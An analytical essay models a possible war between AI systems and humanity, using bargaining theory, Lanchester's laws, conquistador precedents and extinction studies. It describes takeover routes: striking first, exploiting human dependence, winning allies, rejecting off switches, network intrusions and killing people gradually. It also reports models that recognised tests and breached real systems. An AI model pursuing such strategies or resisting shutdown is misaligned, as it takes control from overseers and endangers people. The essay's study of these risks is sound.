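Suppose AI systems would have an 80% chance of winning a war over all resources, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of those resources by fighting. War is then worth 70% of the resources to the AI systems and 10% to people, so both sides gain from any deal that gives the AI systems between 70% and 90%. People would keep between 10% and 30%, which is a bad deal but better than war.

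Such a deal always exists if both sides agree on the odds, can divide the prize and are not risk-seeking, but it may leave the weaker side with very little. The most that people could keep is 1 − p + a, their chance of winning plus the AI systems' losses from fighting.

| AI's chance of winning | Cost of war to AI | Most that people could keep |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 30% |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 15% |
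| 0.99 | 0.10 | 11% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 2% |

One reader of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which applies this model to AI, objected that nobody can negotiate with a hurricane, and that working out how ants might bargain with humans would do little to help the ants. The table supports this objection, because the stronger side has less reason to offer anything as it becomes surer of winning and stands to lose less by fighting.

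People would also concede more to avoid a war that would harm them more. If each side had an even chance of winning and war would do people harm equal to 10% of what is at stake, they would concede at most 60% of it to avoid war. If they relied on AI for hospitals, food deliveries and payments, and the harm would be 40%, they would concede up to 90%. AI systems could therefore gain a great deal without fighting if people found it hard to live without them.

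### Why the two sides might fight anyway

A deal can fail because the sides disagree about who would win. If AI systems put their own chance at 0.8 and people put theirs at 0.5, with the same costs of 0.1 each, the AI systems will hold out for 70% and people for 40%, a total of 110%. Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, which Japan won. Russian leaders had been almost certain of victory, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even. Japan had better intelligence but couldn't use it to win concessions, because the Russians had no reason to believe boasts and a detailed explanation would have given away Japan's plan. When one side knows more about the balance of power, no method of bargaining can guarantee peace, according to Baliga and Sjöström's *Causes of War* (2024).

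In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein expects this problem to be unusually bad between AI systems and people. They would have no earlier war to learn from, and nobody knows how to convert a benchmark score into a chance of victory. Many people may also assume that AI will always obey. A model's strength is even harder to judge when it recognises that it is being tested, as Fable 5.2 did in the vending-machine simulation.

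An advantage to striking first can also rule out a deal. Suppose AI systems would win with probability 0.9 if they struck first but only 0.6 if people did, and that fighting would lose each side the equivalent of a tenth of the disputed resources. The AI systems would then need at least 80% of the resources to resist striking, while people would strike unless the AI systems settled for 70% or less. Fearon doubts that this problem has often caused wars by itself, since Europe's leaders had lived at peace for years with the weapons they used in 1914. It may be a bigger problem between AI systems and people, because a shutdown of data centres and an attack on computer networks would both work much better without warning.

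The hardest problem is that a side whose power is growing can't make believable promises. Suppose the prize yields 100 units this decade and the same in the next, and whoever wins a war takes everything from then on. People would win a war today with probability 0.8, but AI systems would win one next decade with the same probability. In either war, each side loses an amount equal to a tenth of what is at stake.

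For people, fighting today is worth 0.8 × 200 − 20 = 140 units. If they wait, they can get at most 100 this decade. In the next decade, AI systems could expect 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 from a war, so they would fight rather than leave people more than 30. Waiting is therefore worth at most 130, and people would rather attack now, even if the AI systems offered them all 100 units this decade.

Both sides would prefer a deal that gave people everything this decade and 45 units in the next. People would get 145 instead of 140, and AI systems would get 55 instead of the 20 they could expect from a war today. The AI systems could sincerely promise this, but people know that the systems would do better next decade by breaking the promise.

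A smaller shift would make peace possible. If the AI systems' chance of winning rose only to 0.6, people could keep up to 50 units in the second decade, and waiting would be worth up to 150 units. Powell (2006) likewise finds that large, rapid shifts in power can make bargaining break down. Goldstein fears such shifts because AI systems can gain abilities suddenly and may help improve one another. He suggests limiting how fast their capabilities grow.

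Some deals would change the balance of power. For example, accepting an off switch would weaken an AI system in every later negotiation, while winning the right to improve itself would strengthen it.

DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, suggests that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments in ways that humans cannot. Rival AI systems might then reach agreements with one another that none of them could reach with people.

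### Trade as a way out

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that current law makes conflict more likely. Companies own their AI systems and can delete or retrain them at will, so a system with its own goals can expect people to stop it from pursuing those goals. In the paper's model, each side either attacks or leaves the other alone. An attack is an attempt to permanently disempower the other side, which for people includes shutting AI systems down. Each cell lists the AI systems' payoff first and people's second.

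| | People attack | People leave AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of the 3,000 they would get if neither attacked. Threats of punishment don't help, because a system that already expects deletion has nothing to lose. A contract not to fight doesn't help either, because no court would be left to enforce it.

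Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which companies already have. Courts could then enforce small trades, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 trades each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. There is some evidence that trade makes people favor peace. In one experiment they cite, Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace.

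The calculation leaves out discounting, or valuing later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed. But if each trade counts for 0.06% less than the one before, the total never exceeds 5,000, no matter how many trades follow. At one trade a day, that is a discount of about 20% a year. An AI system that saw a 20% chance each year of people cancelling its rights would discount future trades at about that rate. Thousands of trades a day would make peace much more attractive, provided that people still had something to sell.

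Trade also doesn't remove the temptation to strike first out of fear. In the model with contracts, a side that expects an attack still does best by attacking. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help by showing AI systems that people intend to cooperate.

AI systems could use their property to become strong enough to win a conflict easily. Salib and Goldstein accept this possibility, but answer that conflict would be practically certain without rights, so at worst the rights would delay it. That answer depends on the table above. Companies retired many models in 2026 without starting a war, because people could still reliably control those systems. The argument is about stronger systems that don't yet exist, and granting the rights too early could help create them.

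### What an advantage decides in battle

In *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916), the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how skill trades off against numbers. Let A and B be the numbers of fighters on two sides. Each fighter on side A destroys α opponents per hour, and each on side B destroys β. Then

dA/dt = −βB and dB/dt = −αA,

and side A wins if αA² is greater than βB². This is Lanchester's square law. Numbers count twice because a larger force does more damage and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. An army with half the numbers needs fighters four times as effective just to draw, and one with a tenth of the numbers needs fighters a hundred times as effective.

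If 1,000 fighters meet 500 equally good ones, the larger force wins with about 866 fighters left, or √(1,000² − 500²). It can then beat a second group of 500 and have about 707 left. If the two groups of 500 had fought together, the battle would have been a draw. A side that coordinates well can therefore beat a divided opponent of the same total size, which would favour AI systems if their copies worked together while governments didn't.

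The law assumes that everyone can fire at everyone else. When fighters meet one at a time, a side's strength is only proportional to its numbers, so a side with half as many fighters needs only twice the effectiveness to match its opponent. Real battles don't follow either version neatly. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, found that none of the basic laws fitted the daily records of those battles particularly well.

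Still, under the square law, intelligence would do little to help a greatly outnumbered army. The world has roughly 27 million soldiers, and makers will ship around 50,000 humanoid robots in 2026. To match those soldiers in open battle, each robot would have to be about 290,000 times as effective as a soldier, so a competent planner would avoid such a battle.

### Small forces that conquered, and weak sides that won

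Small forces have sometimes conquered much larger societies. In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo uses three cases to argue that an AI might not need more power than everyone else combined to take over the world. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell in 1521. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque set out to seize the main Indian Ocean ports for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, and had completed the plan by 1513, according to Kokotajlo.

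None of them won through superior strength as the square law measures it. Pizarro's men met roughly 5,000 of the emperor's followers, and in an open battle would have had to be nearly 900 times as effective. Instead they ambushed a largely unarmed crowd and took the emperor hostage. Cortés relied on the Aztecs' local enemies, who made up about 98% of his army by Kokotajlo's estimate.

Critics point out that European diseases were devastating the Americas at the time. Kokotajlo replies that disease played no part in Afonso's success. A more serious objection is that all three cases are successes. Around 300 men marched into Florida with Pánfilo de Narváez in 1528, and four survived. The Spaniards also wrote much of the record. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that they presented the conquest as a just war and belittled the people they conquered. Their accounts may well exaggerate how much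 a few clever Spaniards achieved.

The conquistadors' victories show that a small force can win if it finds allies and exploits divisions. An AI system with few robots would also need allies, and could try to win them over with money or persuasion. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo says that reading more history didn't change his overall opinion, though the original essay warns that these cases prove nothing about AI.

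Weaker sides also win by refusing to give up. In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft counted wars since 1800 in which one side had at least ten times the other's material power, measured by population and armed forces. The stronger side won about 70% of them, but the weaker side's share of victories rose from about 12% in the first half of the nineteenth century to more than half after 1950. Strategy seems to explain part of this. The stronger side won about 76% of the wars in which both sides fought the same way, but the weaker side won about 63% of those in which they fought differently, as when guerrillas faced a conventional invasion.

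These figures give people some hope against a stronger AI opponent, but perhaps less than it first appears. Many weaker sides won because a distant power with little at stake gave up and withdrew. AI systems that needed the land would have nowhere else to go and no voters to lose patience. AI systems would also be the weaker side until they controlled most of the world's power, and the same advantages could help them.

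### Breaking into computer networks

AI systems are strongest in digital conflict, where they don't need bodies. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that the two OpenAI models took over a simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The institute had hardened the network and left no deliberate way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. Until April, no model had beaten even the institute's smaller, weakly defended network.

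The test made the attack easier because nobody was defending the network, the models' usual safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A real company might notice an intruder and cut it off. But at $168 an attempt, a million dollars would pay for about 6,000 attempts, and an attacker needs to find only one target whose staff don't notice.

AI models also broke into real systems in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models did so during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. The company judged that the models had ignored evidence that their environment was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done. Meta and Google confirmed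 similar incidents with their own models. In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government didn't learn of it until September.

None of these models is known to have been gathering power for itself. The four Claude models were doing what their testers had asked, but in the wrong place. The incidents are better evidence that capable agents can cross a boundary by accident than that they would start a war. They also show that the people responsible can take months to discover what happened or to tell the victims.

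An attacker who breaks into a network is still far from controlling a country. Owners can disconnect machines, restore backups and run important equipment by hand, though all of this gets harder as more of the economy depends on software. Defenders can also use the same models to find and repair weaknesses first. Which side gains more is uncertain, but the cost of attacking has fallen faster than most organisations replace their old systems.

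### Drones against human pilots

Autonomous drones can already outfly some of the best human pilots on a racecourse. *Champion-Level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes races between a drone called Swift and three human champions. Using an onboard camera and other sensors, Swift won 15 of 25 races. Most of its losses came from crashes. In 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions at a competition in Abu Dhabi.

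Aerial combat is harder to judge. In a 2020 contest run by the Pentagon's research agency, an AI pilot beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, but the fights were simulated and the AI always had its opponent's exact position. Drone races also differ from combat, because the drones follow a course they have practised and nobody shoots at them or jams their signals.

The ability to copy a piloting program may matter more than how well it flies, because copies of one program can fly every drone that factories produce. Under Lanchester's square law, doubling the number of drones in a battle increases a force's strength as much as making each drone four times as effective. For now, people own the factories and decide which side the drones fight for.

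### Whether people could survive

Killing every human being would be much harder than winning a war. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, considered whether an AI system could cause human extinction with nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. They concluded that this would be immensely difficult with any of the three, but they couldn't rule it out. Vermeer, who wrote about the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, finds pandemics and nuclear war more tangible concerns than AI doom. He regards disease as the biggest threat of the three, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*.

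The study found that to cause human extinction, an AI system would have to aim for it, control key physical systems, and persuade or deceive people into helping while avoiding detection. It would also have to keep running without human maintenance, which no AI system can do yet.

People are hard to wipe out because they are numerous and live across so much of the Earth. Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) estimated that more than five billion people could starve after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Even then, more than a billion people would probably survive. A disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000 survivors.

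Those 800,000 might not recover, though. If they were scattered at random, a city of a million would have about 100 survivors, most of them strangers to each other. Very small groups are vulnerable to accidents and inbreeding, as the Neanderthals may have been. But humanity's ancestors may have recovered from a much smaller population. Hu, Hao and colleagues (2023) inferred from modern DNA that these ancestors fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals some 900,000 years ago and stayed near that number for more than 100,000 years, though other geneticists dispute this.

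Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI system in control wouldn't have to kill everyone at once. It could order some people to kill others, or have a small group build weapons under a false pretext. Past genocides needed only simple technology. If people never regained control, the system could take as long as it needed.

This is a strong reply to arguments based on human numbers and geography, because these protect people much better from a single disaster than from a permanent ruler. But it assumes that control would last, and many conquerors have found keeping control the hardest part. The native population of central Mexico fell by perhaps 80–90% in the century after Cortés arrived, mostly from disease, yet the survivors' descendants outlasted Spanish rule. However, the Spanish wanted native people as workers and taxpayers,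 and AI systems might eventually not need humans for either purpose.

Lasting control would also remove the threat of human resistance, which is one motive for killing people, but it would not remove the competition for land and energy. In Fearon's model, the share that a purely self-interested ruler leaves to others depends on their chance of winning a war and on how much that war would destroy. Under lasting control, both would be close to zero.
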